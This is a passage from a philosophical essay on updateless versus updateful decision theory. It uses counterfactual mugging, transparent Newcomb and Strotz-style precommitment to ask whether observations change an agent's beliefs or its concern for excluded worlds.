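0.009 × (1 − *x*)² + 0.0891 × *x*²

and the minimum is at *x* = 0.009 / 0.0981, which is the conditioned probability. What she writes after a positive result has no effect on her accuracy in the worlds where the result is negative, so this problem is separable too.

If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, the best number to write after a positive result would be 0. The uniqueness result therefore needs a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which every probability function assigns itself a higher expected accuracy than it assigns any alternative. Without strict propriety, Greaves and Wallace can show only that an agent should hold beliefs that maximize expected accuracy as calculated with the conditioned probabilities, as Schoenfield (2017) explains in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*.

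Schoenfield's main point is that their result also requires that the propositions the agent might learn form a partition, and that the agent be certain that whatever it learns is true. The first condition can easily fail. Suppose the lab reports every positive result and also mentions a high reading when there is one. High readings occur in two thirds of ill patients who test positive and in one ninth of healthy patients who do. The doctor learns only "positive". That proposition is also true in worlds where the lab would have mentioned a high reading, and conditioning on it gives a 9.2 percent probability of illness, so she treats. But she should also account for the lab not mentioning a high reading. The weights are then 0.003 for illness and 0.0792 for health, which makes the probability of illness about 3.6 percent, so she shouldn't treat.

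Schoenfield proves that the most accurate rule in general is to condition on the fact that one learned a proposition, instead of on the proposition itself. If each world includes everything the agent observes, dropping the worlds that conflict with the observation follows this rule. For example, a doctor who hears only "positive" drops the worlds where she hears "positive, high reading".

The accuracy argument is less persuasive if the weights are degrees of concern. Expected accuracy then means accuracy averaged across worlds, weighted by how much the doctor cares about each. She writes 9.2 percent because, among the worlds with a positive result, she cares about ten times as much about the ones where the patient is healthy. That is an odd reason for a medical estimate. Someone who cared only about the worlds where the patient is ill would write 100 percent, and the theorem would not rule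 this out. The mathematics still works with concern in place of belief, but the argument no longer connects accuracy with what is likely to be true.

The last of these arguments is the Dutch book that the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller made well known, and which Greaves adapted to branching worlds. Suppose the first doctor plans to jump to 20 percent after a positive result, when conditioning would give 9.17 percent. A dollar is worth the same to her in every world, and a bookmaker knows her plan. Before the test, she sells him a ticket for $9.17 that pays $100 if the patient is ill, and they agree to cancel the sale if the result is negative. She also buys a ticket from him for $1.06 that pays $10.83 if the result is positive. Both prices are fair by her present weights. If the result is negative, she loses $1.06. If it is positive, she collects $10.83, now values the $100 ticket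 at $20, and buys it back at that price. She has then received $20 and paid $21.06, so she again loses $1.06.

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, gives the general theorem, which he credits to Bruno de Finetti. An agent with a single fixed response to each piece of evidence is open to such a trap if and only if it doesn't condition. The assumption of a single response is essential. Pettigrew's example is a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane will hit one of four towns. She gives Panama City 60 percent and Pensacola 20 percent, then learns that it hit Florida, which leaves only these two. Conditioning gives 75 and 25 percent. Suppose her rule instead allows either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20, so that she never conditions. She is still safe from every such bookmaker as long as her original beliefs are a suitable average of the ones the rule allows.

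After a positive result, the second doctor, who never conditions, would pay up to $9.17 for the $100 ticket. She pays the price and collects any winnings only in worlds where the result was positive, so she weighs 0.009 × $100 against 0.0981 times the price. The bookmaker makes no money from her. She also won't buy a ticket that pays if the result was negative, however much she cares about the negative worlds, because the bookmaker offers it after a positive result and she would be paying for it only in worlds where it is worthless. The trap catches an agent that changes the ratio between the weights of surviving worlds, whether or not the agent has set the other weights to zero.

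These arguments assess a rule before the evidence arrives. Pettigrew points out that getting from "plan to condition" to "condition when the time comes" takes a further assumption, such as the principle that a rational person carries out her plans, which he has himself rejected. Others doubt that past beliefs should constrain present ones at all. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, appeals to the view that "you" are not a unified decision-maker over time, and according to *Dynamic rationality*, most philosophers seem to think rationality consists in fitting beliefs to present evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, disagrees, arguing that an agent should sometimes keep beliefs that its present evidence no longer supports, partly because dropping them would make its beliefs less accurate and expose it to simple Dutch books.

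In separable problems, this dispute makes little difference to what the second doctor does. She doesn't need a principle telling her to stick to her plan, because her weights haven't changed since she made it, and by those weights treating after a positive result is still best.

### Concern without influence

If the two doctors always behave alike, the second one's concern for excluded worlds may seem empty. A LessWrong commenter raised this objection with Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that agents whose way of deciding is stable under reflection don't stop caring about such worlds. The commenter argued that an agent who has made an observation can't affect worlds where it would have observed something else, that it would be crazy to base one's actions on something one can't affect, and that not caring about something means not basing one's actions on it. The commenter allowed for exceptions,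 such as decisions that correlate with those of a copy of oneself, but didn't think they were relevant to ordinary observations.

In a separable problem the claim about influence is true. Nothing the doctor does after a positive result changes any payoff in the negative worlds, so she can ignore them, and considering them would waste effort. The definition of caring is harder to accept. A mother whose son is at sea for three weeks without a radio can do nothing for him, and she may go about her work exactly as she would if she didn't care. Few of us would say that she stopped caring when he lost contact and started again when he reached port. When we say she cares, we mean partly that she would act if she could.

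One might reply that the son exists, whereas an excluded world may not. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that only one world is real, but it depends on what exists, not on what the agent can influence. A defender of the caring reading could also point out that, under a strict application of the definition, the second doctor stops caring about the negative worlds as soon as she sees a positive result, though none of her weights have changed. In a separable problem, every agent would then count as having stopped caring, whether or not it conditions. It would be true there to describe conditioning as a loss of concern, but this wouldn't distinguish the doctor who conditions from the one who doesn't.

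It seems better to say that a doctor who has stopped caring about the excluded worlds and one who still cares, with no effect, behave the same way in separable problems, so we can't tell them apart by their choices there. The second doctor can't cite her treatment decisions as evidence that she still cares, nor can the commenter cite them as evidence that she doesn't. To tell the two doctors apart by what they do, we would need a case like counterfactual mugging, in which treating a patient who tested positive changes what happens in the worlds where the test came back negative.

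## When the choice still affects excluded worlds

Suppose an insurer can predict, without error, whether each of the two doctors treats patients who test positive. If it expects a doctor to treat them, it adds a charge worth 1 to her patient's bill whenever the test is negative. After a positive result, the doctor who conditions gives the negative worlds zero weight and treats as before. The doctor who never conditions still gives those worlds their total prior weight of 0.9019. For her, treating gains 0.4545 in the positive worlds and loses 0.9019 in the negative ones, so she doesn't treat. The insurer's charge makes this a linked problem, in which the action after one observation affects payoffs in worlds where the agent observes something else.

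### The part of the sum that conditioning deletes

Hold fixed what the agent would do after every other observation, and vary only the action *a* that it takes now, after observing *o*. By the prior weights, its policy is then worth

V(*a*) = S(*a*) + X(*a*)

where S(*a*) is the sum of weight times utility over the surviving worlds, which contain *o*, and X(*a*) is the same sum over the excluded worlds. Conditioning deletes X(*a*) and divides S(*a*) by the total weight of the survivors. In a separable problem X(*a*) is the same for every action, so deleting it makes no difference. In a linked problem X(*a*) varies with *a*.

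A link between worlds doesn't always change the choice. The two doctors disagree only if the excluded worlds favour the opposite action strongly enough to outweigh the surviving ones. If the insurer's charge were below about 0.50, the doctor who never conditions would also treat.

In counterfactual mugging the agent has seen tails, and the two parts are easy to separate.

| | S: tails worlds | X: heads worlds | Sum |
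|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50 | 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The whole case for paying is the $5,000 in the X column, and conditioning removes it.

An agent could also withdraw only some of its concern. If it keeps a fraction *k* of its concern for the heads worlds, it pays when *k* × $5,000 is more than $50, so with Nesov's amounts anyone who keeps more than 1 percent pays. If the prize were only $101, an agent would have to keep more than 99 percent to pay. An onlooker could therefore estimate how much concern an agent has left by varying the prize, which is impossible in separable problems. But the estimate depends on how much the agent trusts Omega. Someone who cares fully about both worlds, but thinks that paying makes a favourable prediction only 1 percentage point more likely, would make the same choices as someone who trusts Omega fully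 and keeps 1 percent of their concern.

Linked problems also occur without a perfect predictor. A shopkeeper who prosecutes thieves may spend more on each case than the stolen goods were worth. Once a theft has happened, he loses money on the case, and part of the benefit of his policy lies in worlds where nobody stole from him because people knew he would prosecute. Prosecuting one thief usually also deters the next, and that benefit comes in worlds the theft hasn't excluded. Nesov's stipulation that you will never see Omega again removes this reason to pay.

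### Paying to bind oneself

Before the toss, an updateful agent also values the plan of paying at $4,950. But it knows that it will refuse after tails and that Omega will predict this, so it expects to get nothing. It should therefore buy a device that would force it to pay, at any price below $4,950, as long as a dollar is worth the same to it in every world and Omega's prediction takes the device into account.

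Suppose the agent buys the device for $4,000 and the coin lands tails. It would now pay almost $100 to have the device removed. If it could do so, Omega would have predicted the removal, so the device is worth buying only if the agent can't have it removed later.

The agent wouldn't need to be forced to pay on tails if Omega let it answer before hearing how the coin landed. It would agree to pay because heads would still have a weight of 0.5. It would therefore pay up to $4,950 to avoid hearing the result before answering. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because in a linked problem the actions that look best after each observation may not together form the best policy.

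Economists have analysed the wish to bind one's later self since Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which studies a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. The paper opens with Odysseus telling his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz's consumer weights each future pleasure by how far away it is, so the weights shift as time passes, even if everything happens as the consumer expected.

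For example, suppose a pleasure has a weight of 1 now, 0.5 if it is a year away and 0.4 if it is two years away. The consumer can have a pleasure worth 100 in one year or 150 in two. Today these are worth 50 and 60, so the consumer plans to wait. A year later they are worth 100 and 75, so the consumer takes the earlier one instead. Strotz proves that someone who keeps reconsidering will always stick to the original plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the later pleasure is worth more both today (96 against 80) and a year later (120 against 100).

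According to Strotz, someone who foresees such a reversal can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for misbehaving. He thinks this explains why people accept low returns on savings plans that tie up their money, and he has his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine. The other option is "consistent planning", which means rejecting any plan one won't carry out and choosing the best of the rest. Consistent planning doesn't help the agent facing Omega, because the only plan it will carry out after tails is to refuse, and so it gets nothing.

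Conditioning preserves the relative weights of all surviving worlds, much as discounting at a constant rate preserves the relative weights of all future dates. The agent facing Omega still reverses its plan, because its weights go from equal to zero for heads and one for tails. Strotz's consumer takes past consumption as given because nothing done today can change it. An excluded world in a separable problem is like a past date, since the agent's choice can't affect it. In a linked problem, the agent can still improve the outcome in the excluded world, as if today's choice could change past consumption.

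### New knowledge or new aims

The agent in the mugging and Strotz's consumer both go back on a plan, and economists often call both cases dynamic inconsistency. Shefrin (2025), for example, applies the term to procrastination and to changing one's mind about risks as events unfold. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency. It illustrates the problem with people who value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but who, from a year away, would much rather wait the extra week for $200.

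Strotz was more careful about the cause. He says that a person drops yesterday's plan even though his knowledge of the future hasn't changed, because today he is "a different person with a new discount function". His model has no risk or uncertainty. To see whether a reversal caused by evidence is of the same kind, we can ask whether it would still happen if the earlier self had all the later self's information. Strotz's consumer can know everything about the next two years, plan to wait, and still change course. But if the agent in the mugging knew before the toss that the coin would land tails, it would no longer want the device.

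This seems to favour the belief reading, on which the agent's aims stay the same and it has merely learned how the coin landed. But if the later self knows more than the earlier one and wants the same things, it is puzzling that the earlier self would pay to overrule it. We don't usually pay to stop ourselves from acting on better information. A defender of the belief reading can answer that the device is meant to secure a favourable prediction, which requires the later self to pay, rather than to correct a mistake. That seems to explain well why the earlier self wants the device, but it gives the later self no reason to pay without one.

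The concern reading avoids this puzzle. The earlier self cares about heads and tails equally and the later self cares only about tails, so it isn't surprising that the earlier self would pay to constrain the later one. This reading also easily explains the result of sharing information, because news of tails makes the agent stop caring about heads, and hearing it sooner only makes that change happen sooner. The thought experiment therefore shows that the agent's change has a different cause in the mugging than in Strotz's case, but it doesn't show whether the news changed a belief or an aim.

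In 2022 a contributor to the LessWrong discussions used his own preferences to argue that evidence can change what a person wants. At 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a bell will ring at 8. If he must stub his toe in one of the two cases, he doesn't mind which. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much rather it happen to the version of him in the world where the bell didn't ring. An obvious reply is that he cared about himself all along and has now found out which world is real.

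He therefore changes the example. Someone makes a copy of him at 7 a.m. and sends the two men to different cities, only one of which has a bell that will ring at 8. Until then, neither man knows which city he is in, so each is indifferent between stubbing his own toe and the other man stubbing his. After the bell, the man who heard it strongly prefers that the other stub his toe. Both cities are real, so he hasn't learned that the other man doesn't exist. The original man, told before the copying what would happen, cared about both of his successors, and by 8:01 each of them cares mainly about himself. Concern has therefore narrowed at some point, even if perhaps each man cared only about himself from the moment of copying and was unsure which one he was. One could say that the original man always cared about "the real me" and that the meaning of this phrase changed, but he thinks this amounts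 to the same thing.

The argument is convincing for the two cities, where evidence only tells each man which one he is. The case can also be turned into a linked problem without a predictor, in which every world is real. Suppose copy A can press a button that costs him $1 and gives copy B $2, while B's button does nothing. Before either man knows his letter, both are willing to press. Once A sees that he is A, he refuses if he is selfish.

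The argument from the coin case needs another premise, that a world the coin has ruled out is enough like the other city for someone to go on caring about it. Anyone who thinks only one world is real can say that the man stopped worrying about the silent world because it doesn't exist. The contributor doesn't claim that rationality settles this. In the two-city case, a fairly altruistic person would still pay $1 to give his counterpart $2, because money does as much good in one city as in the other. In the coin case, people differ over whether they care about those who would have lived in the other world, and he thinks a mind could work either way.

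He imagines a creature whose goals change every midnight. On Monday it wants to create beauty, and on Tuesday it wants to create joy. On Monday it would stop the change if it could, but on Tuesday it has no reason to return to Monday's projects and isn't irrational to pursue its new ones. If conditioning is a similar change, the agent's wish, before the toss, to bind itself gives it no reason to pay afterwards. He therefore doubts that stability under self-modification is much of an argument for giving up money in such problems.

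According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone too fragmented over time to have any lasting concerns. The puzzling cases are those where a person's concerns last but their choices serve those concerns badly. The concern reading makes the mugging less puzzling by denying that the relevant concern lasts. The agent still has some lasting concerns, since it wants money after the toss and wants it in the tails worlds as much as before.

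Others, such as DiGiovanni, would remove the puzzle on either reading by applying standards of rationality to a person only at a single time, which the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality. Strotz wrote that an individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and that comparing their interests is difficult in the same way as comparing the interests of different people. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, a LessWrong post, argues that you should commit to taking one box if you can do so beforehand, but should take both boxes if you are deciding in the moment. A reply objects that someone choosing a program for an AI has to pick one way of deciding, and that a program that takes the best action at each moment does badly in such problems.

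Dynamic inconsistency also requires a time before the agent had the evidence. Suppose Omega says that it tossed a coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Because the sky is blue, it asks you for $100. If the sky were green, it would have rewarded people if it had predicted that you would pay. You have always known that the sky is blue. An updateful agent would refuse at every moment of its life, so it never reverses a plan or wants to bind itself. An updateless agent whose prior gives weight to a green sky still pays. The two agents disagree about the excluded worlds, but neither is inconsistent over time, so any argument for paying here must rest on something other than regret about a broken plan.

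### When the choice affects what the agent sees

In the mugging, what you would do has no effect on how the coin lands, but in the transparent Newcomb problem it affects whether the large box is full. There are two transparent boxes, and the small one always holds $1,000. Omega considers what you would do if you saw the large box full, and puts $10,000 in it if you would then leave the small box behind. You see that the large box is full. Should you take both?

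Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they bring about, favors taking both boxes, and so does evidential decision theory, because you can see that taking both gives you $11,000 instead of $10,000. An updateless agent compares policies instead. Suppose Omega is right 99 percent of the time and that you would take the small box if the large one were empty, which costs you nothing here.

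| If the large box is full | Omega right (0.99) | Omega wrong (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Full, $10,000 | Empty, $1,000 | $9,910 |
| Take both | Empty, $1,000 | Full, $11,000 | $1,100 |

Leaving the small box is the better policy if Omega is right more than about 53 percent of the time.

The agent's choice now affects what it sees. The worlds with a full box have a total weight of 0.99 if its policy is to leave the small box and 0.01 if its policy is to take both, so it matters whether the agent divides by that weight. If it divides, leaving the small box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so it takes both. If it doesn't divide, leaving the small box is worth 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $11,000 = $110, so it leaves the small box.

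The undivided sum's ranking depends on the choice of zero, as the pseudo-Bayesian ranking did, so it is not a reliable way for an agent to stop caring about excluded worlds and still get the large prize. If we subtract 10,500 from every outcome, the sums become −495 and 5, and the agent takes both boxes.

The contributor with the bell discusses a stricter version, in which Omega fills the large box only if you would leave the small one whatever you see. Someone sees that the large box is empty. Before looking, he cared about all his possible selves in proportion to their probability, but now he stops caring about those who saw a full box. He would have liked to commit beforehand to leaving the small box, and an evidential decision theorist would have been wise not to look. In the discussion, a reader pointed out that leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't make the selves who see a full box any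 richer, only more likely to exist. Continuing to care about excluded worlds in this problem therefore means caring about which worlds come about, while in the mugging it means caring about how well a given world goes.

How Omega makes its prediction also matters. If it runs a detailed simulation of you looking at a full box, you can't conclude from seeing a full box that you are outside the simulation. A world where the real box is empty can contain a simulated person who sees a full one, so the observation no longer excludes that world. An updateful altruist could then leave the small box for the sake of whoever is outside, though someone who cares only about his own experiences would have no such reason. Another reader objected that the altruist must also guess what the simulation is for, since a different predictor might be rewarding people who take both boxes.

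Ordinary updating gives its worst advice in a 2014 problem where the choice affects whether the chooser exists. Omega wakes you from suspension in 2100 and gives you a button that will seriously harm you if you press it. It gives you the button only if humanity has flourished and it predicted that you would press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise it would have woken you without a button, and the conscious observer now deciding whether to press would not exist.

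Suppose a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000, extinction 0 and the harm −1. Suppose also that flourishing and extinction each have a prior weight of 0.5, and that Omega is again right 99 percent of the time.

| | Worlds with the button | Worlds without it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1 = 494.5 | 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 | 499.5 |
| Don't press | 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 | 0.495 × 1,000 = 495 | 500 |

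The prior weights favor not pressing, because pressing has no effect on humanity and harms the agent half the time. An agent that conditions keeps only the worlds with the button. Their total weight is 0.5 under either policy, so pressing is worth 989 and not pressing is worth 10. The agent therefore presses, as if hurting itself could save humanity. But pressing only makes it more likely that the agent gets the button in a world where humanity is doing well. The deleted column shows that if the agent doesn't press, humanity does as well in the worlds without the button as it does in the worlds with the button when the agent presses.

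The concern reading doesn't solve the agent's problem here. The total weight is the same for both policies, so the undivided sum is also higher for pressing, wherever the zero of utility is set. Only someone with the strange selfishness of the pseudo-Bayesian agent would really want to press.

The bad advice to press comes from letting the weights of the remaining worlds vary with the action, not from conditioning alone. A causal decision theorist who sees the button also conditions, but he settles on some probability that humanity survived and holds it fixed while comparing actions. Whatever that probability is, pressing leaves him worse off by 1, so he doesn't press. One could also exclude a world only if the agent wouldn't hold the button there under any policy. All four combinations of humanity's fate and Omega's accuracy then remain, and the agent doesn't press. But the evidence then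 depends on which actions are available. If the button were stuck, half of these combinations would be excluded, although the agent would see the same thing.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent would pay beforehand to bind itself to leave the small box, because that leads Omega to fill the large one. In the button problem, it would pay up to 0.5 beforehand to bind itself not to press. An agent that conditions therefore acts against its earlier wishes in both problems, though those wishes are of very different kinds.

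### A mugging on both sides of the coin

An agent that refuses to pay in the one-sided mugging can say that refusing left it better off, because the coin landed tails and it still has its $100. It loses this defence if Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value |
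|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The self who sees heads and the self who sees tails both do better under a policy of always paying than under a policy of never paying, so each can prefer always paying without caring about the other. In the one-sided case, the self who sees tails loses $100 under a policy of paying and nothing under a policy of refusing, so refusing is worse only for the self who sees heads.

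An agent that conditions may still refuse to pay. After tails, paying costs it $100, and whether it gets the $10,000 depends on what it would have done after heads. If it treats that as fixed, refusing leaves it $100 better off. The same reasoning applies after heads, so the agent refuses either way and gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Here the players are two possible selves of one agent, and only one of them ever exists if the coin's other outcome isn't real.

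*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, discusses a similar conflict between single acts and whole plans. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act you know makes you worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a version for sequences of choices. In the two-sided mugging, the principle for acts favours refusing, while a similar principle for policies would rule out never paying. The post replies that an agent controls only its present choice, so the best plan can differ from the best acts when the agent's preferences at different points conflict. An agent who has seen tails can choose only whether to pay now, not the policy of always paying.

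An evidential decision theorist may pay even if he gives the heads worlds no weight. After tails, he compares the money he expects if he pays with the money he expects if he refuses. Because heads and tails are symmetrical, he would have reasoned the same way on heads, so his choice now is strong evidence of what he would have chosen then. Suppose he thinks that if he pays now, there is a 95 percent chance that he would have paid on heads, and that if he refuses, the chance is 5 percent. The expected value of paying is then 0.95 × $10,000 − $100 = $9,400, and the expected value of refusing is 0.05 × $10,000 = $500. He should pay if paying raises the chance that he would have paid on heads by more than 1 percentage point.

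The $10,000 arrives in a tails world, which he still cares about, so it still counts after conditioning. In the one-sided mugging, no payoff in the tails worlds depends on what he would have done after heads, and he refuses. His payment in the two-sided case is therefore no sign that he still cares about excluded worlds. That payment also depends on his not knowing what he would have done after heads. If Omega gave or withheld the $10,000 before asking for the $100, he would already know whether he had won it and would learn nothing more from paying, so he would refuse. If he would have reasoned the same way after heads, Omega would have given him nothing.

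## Whether the agent's values change or only its position

The man who heard the bell could say that his values never changed, because he always cared about the world he was in and only learned from the bell which one that was. This is the strongest alternative to saying that evidence changes what an agent cares about. It makes his concern indexical, meaning that its object depends on who, when or where he is. "My world" refers to different worlds for different people, as "here" refers to different places.

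### One function for every position

Suppose an agent observes *o*. If evidence changes its concern, the agent replaces its old weights with new ones:

c_o(*w*) = c(*w*) if *o* occurs in *w*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then takes the action with the largest Σ c_o(*w*) × u(*w*, *a*), where u(*w*, *a*) is the utility of *w* if the agent does *a* now and acts as it usually would in every other situation.

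The alternative gives the agent a single function G, which it never revises. G has two inputs, the agent's position (what it has observed so far) and a world:

G(*o*, *w*) = c(*w*) if *o* occurs in *w*, and 0 otherwise.

At position *o*, the agent takes the action *a* that maximizes Σ G(*o*, *w*) × u(*w*, *a*). In counterfactual mugging, G is a small table.

| Position | Weight of heads | Weight of tails |
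|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After seeing heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| After seeing tails | 0 | 0.5 |

The first agent overwrites its weights when it sees the coin. The second has the whole table from the start and looks up the row for its position. G(*o*, *w*) equals c_o(*w*) for every observation and world, so the two sums are equal term by term, and the agents rank their actions the same way in every problem, separable or linked. Both refuse to pay after tails, and before the toss both would buy a device that forced them to pay. Describing the agent's concern as fixed therefore doesn't remove the dynamic inconsistency.

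The entries of G can still represent degrees of concern. But an agent could also care only about its own world and use the weights as the probability that each world is its own. This is the ordinary reading of the weights as beliefs, with the agent's aim stated explicitly.

A change in values is easy to rewrite as a fixed function. The creature whose goals change every midnight has a fixed function that assigns beauty to Monday and joy to Tuesday, but few people would conclude that its goals never change. The fixed description is informative only if we can recognise the function as a single aim. "Help the world I am in" is one short rule that covers every position, while the creature's function needs a separate entry for each day. This favours the fixed description for the man with the bell, but it relies on a judgement about which rules are natural, which his choices don't settle.

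### Caring about one's own future

People already have a concern of this kind. On Tuesday a man dreads Wednesday's visit to the dentist, and on Thursday he hardly minds that it hurt. We wouldn't normally say that his values changed on Wednesday. On both days he cares about the pain still ahead of him, and by Thursday the visit is over. Christian Tarsney and his host discuss this tendency to care more about our future experiences than our past ones in the podcast episode *Christian Tarsney on future bias*.

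We can describe Strotz's consumer in the same way. He always gives the same delay the same weight, so we could say that he has had one function of delay all his life, rather than a new discount function each day. On either description, he abandons his plan to wait for the larger pleasure.

These comparisons make the fixed description sound natural, but they don't show that the concern is reasonable. Tarsney suggests that if there is no fundamental asymmetry between past and future, perhaps we should be as calm about our own mortality as we are about not having always existed. Someone who thinks all worlds are equally real can argue similarly that being in one of them is no reason to be indifferent to the rest. The comparison with the past also fails in the respect that matters most for linked problems. Nothing the man does on Thursday can change Wednesday's pain, so his indifference does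 no harm, but an agent facing Omega can still affect what happens in the heads world.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how to design an agent that cares about itself more than others, and finds three ways in current theory. The agent's utility can depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a learning agent that maximises the reward it receives. The agent can also have a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent, written in when it is created. Or it can start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

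The perception design is much like G, since "my perceptions" always refers to whoever is having them. The design that narrows with each observation applies the loss-of-concern reading to people rather than worlds. Dai notes that both kinds of agent refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. He thinks the design with a built-in description doesn't apply to humans, because we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains.

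A commenter objected that an agent needs no description of itself, because it can point at itself. Similarly, the same file address refers to different data on different computers. This explains well how people could be selfish without a built-in description of themselves, but such an address is indexical. If someone copies the whole computer, the address on each machine refers to that machine's own files.

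Copying people causes the same problem. Another reader doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer, so Dai offered a case without a coin. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist prefers the 2 units, since both copies will be his future selves. The copy who chooses, if he is the same kind of egoist, takes the 1 unit. The original egoist would therefore want to turn himself into another kind of agent beforehand.

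Ignorance might explain the conflict in the mugging, but it can't explain this one, because the egoist can know every detail of the experiment in advance, including which body will choose. He and the chooser both want pleasure "for me", but the phrase covers two people when he uses it and only one when the chooser does. The same fixed function still describes them both, even though they want different things.

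Dai adds elsewhere that an updateless agent may value its copies differently, as long as the values it assigns don't depend on what it observes. Its utility function could count only the pleasure in one of two bodies. The man in the other body would then give up his own pleasure for the first man's, which is not what we usually mean by selfishness.

The phrase "for me" also needs a definition. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) studies this using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she doesn't remember the first awakening. Armstrong finds that a selfish Beauty who defines herself physically bets as if tails had a probability of 2/3, while one who defines herself psychologically bets as if it were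 1/2. Both results need an extra principle about which details are irrelevant. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents that can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. He prefers to start from an agent's preferences and infer a useful concept of identity from them. If he is right, "I always cared about my own world" doesn't yet specify what the agent cared about in cases where "I" can be defined in more than one way.

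Dai then considers what a selfish agent should do about its values. An AI would judge its decision theory by that same theory, so one whose concern narrows with each observation would conclude that freezing its present values serves them best. Humans judge themselves by something else, which Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy" and finds mysterious. A person could decide that letting observations change his values was a mistake, and restore his earlier values. If he restores the values he had before his first observation, he is no longer selfish. Or he could keep a decision theory that looks irrational, because he values having one that isn't too alien. Dai doesn't choose among these options, and concludes only that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

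The choice between the two descriptions matters for rewinding. If observations changed your values, there is an earlier set to return to, and you could regard the change as damage. If you have always had G, the weights in its first row are what the same concern amounts to for someone who has seen nothing, not older values, so there is nothing to restore. On either description, complete rewinding would probably take a person to a state that no human has ever been in, because babies don't seem to start out impartial between all possible observers and then narrow their concern. Dai asked the contributor with the bell whether he would stop himself becoming more parochial after being copied. The contributor said he would want to go on caring about his copies, but saw no particular need to undo earlier changes.

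### Keeping part of the concern

Most people probably care about excluded worlds to some degree, but not fully. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a forum post, discusses the intuition that we needn't care much about dying if an identical copy lives on. This intuition extends only partly to copies in other quantum branches and even less to copies in other possible worlds, and according to the post, we don't seem to have a theory that explains why.

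An agent that keeps a fraction *k* of its concern for the heads worlds pays Omega when *k* times the prize exceeds the price. In Dai's example the prize is $101, so *k* must be above about 0.99. He chose it so that a fully updateless agent would still pay but someone who cared slightly less about the other world wouldn't. He took partial concern seriously because he had doubts about how selfish values fit with updatelessness.

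Partial concern also limits the agent's loss, as judged by its earlier standards. If the price is $100, the agent refuses only when the prize is below $100 / *k*. By the prior weights, refusing gives up half the difference between the prize and the price, which is at most $50 × (1/*k* − 1). This limit is $50 if *k* is 0.5 and $4,950 if *k* is 0.01, and there is no limit if the agent has no concern left.

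A fraction strictly between zero and one can also make the agent's choice depend on how finely we divide its evidence. Suppose a world loses half its weight whenever an observation conflicts with it. Omega tells the agent that the coin landed tails, then shows it the coin. If these count as two observations, heads keeps a quarter of its weight, and the agent pays only for a prize above $400 instead of $200. Full conditioning and full concern avoid this problem because multiplying by zero or one twice has the same effect as multiplying once. An agent that uses a fraction can avoid it by applying *k* just once to each world that conflicts with its total evidence, so that G(*o*, *w*) = *k* × c(*w*) for every excluded world. The fixed function describes this agent more clearly, because the rule refers to the agent's whole position and not to how it got there.

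Dai also suggested that a person's utility might have two parts. One part, R, concerns other people and never updates, while the other, S, concerns oneself and changes with observation. After observing *o*, the person values an action at

Σ c(*w*) × R(*w*, *a*) over all worlds, plus Σ c(*w*) × S(*w*, *a*) over worlds containing *o*.

Suppose a share *r* of the value of each dollar lies in the good it does for others. After tails, paying costs 0.5 × $100 and gains 0.5 × *r* × $10,000, so this person pays if *r* is above 0.01. When the price and prize are both in dollars, she behaves exactly like someone who keeps a fraction *k* = *r* of all her concern. But if both are donations to a hospital, she pays whenever the prize is larger, and if both are private pleasures, she never pays. Someone who keeps half of all her concern wants a prize worth at least twice the price in either case. The contributor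 with the bell describes himself much as Dai suggests, with altruistic preferences that are roughly stable and indexical ones that aren't.

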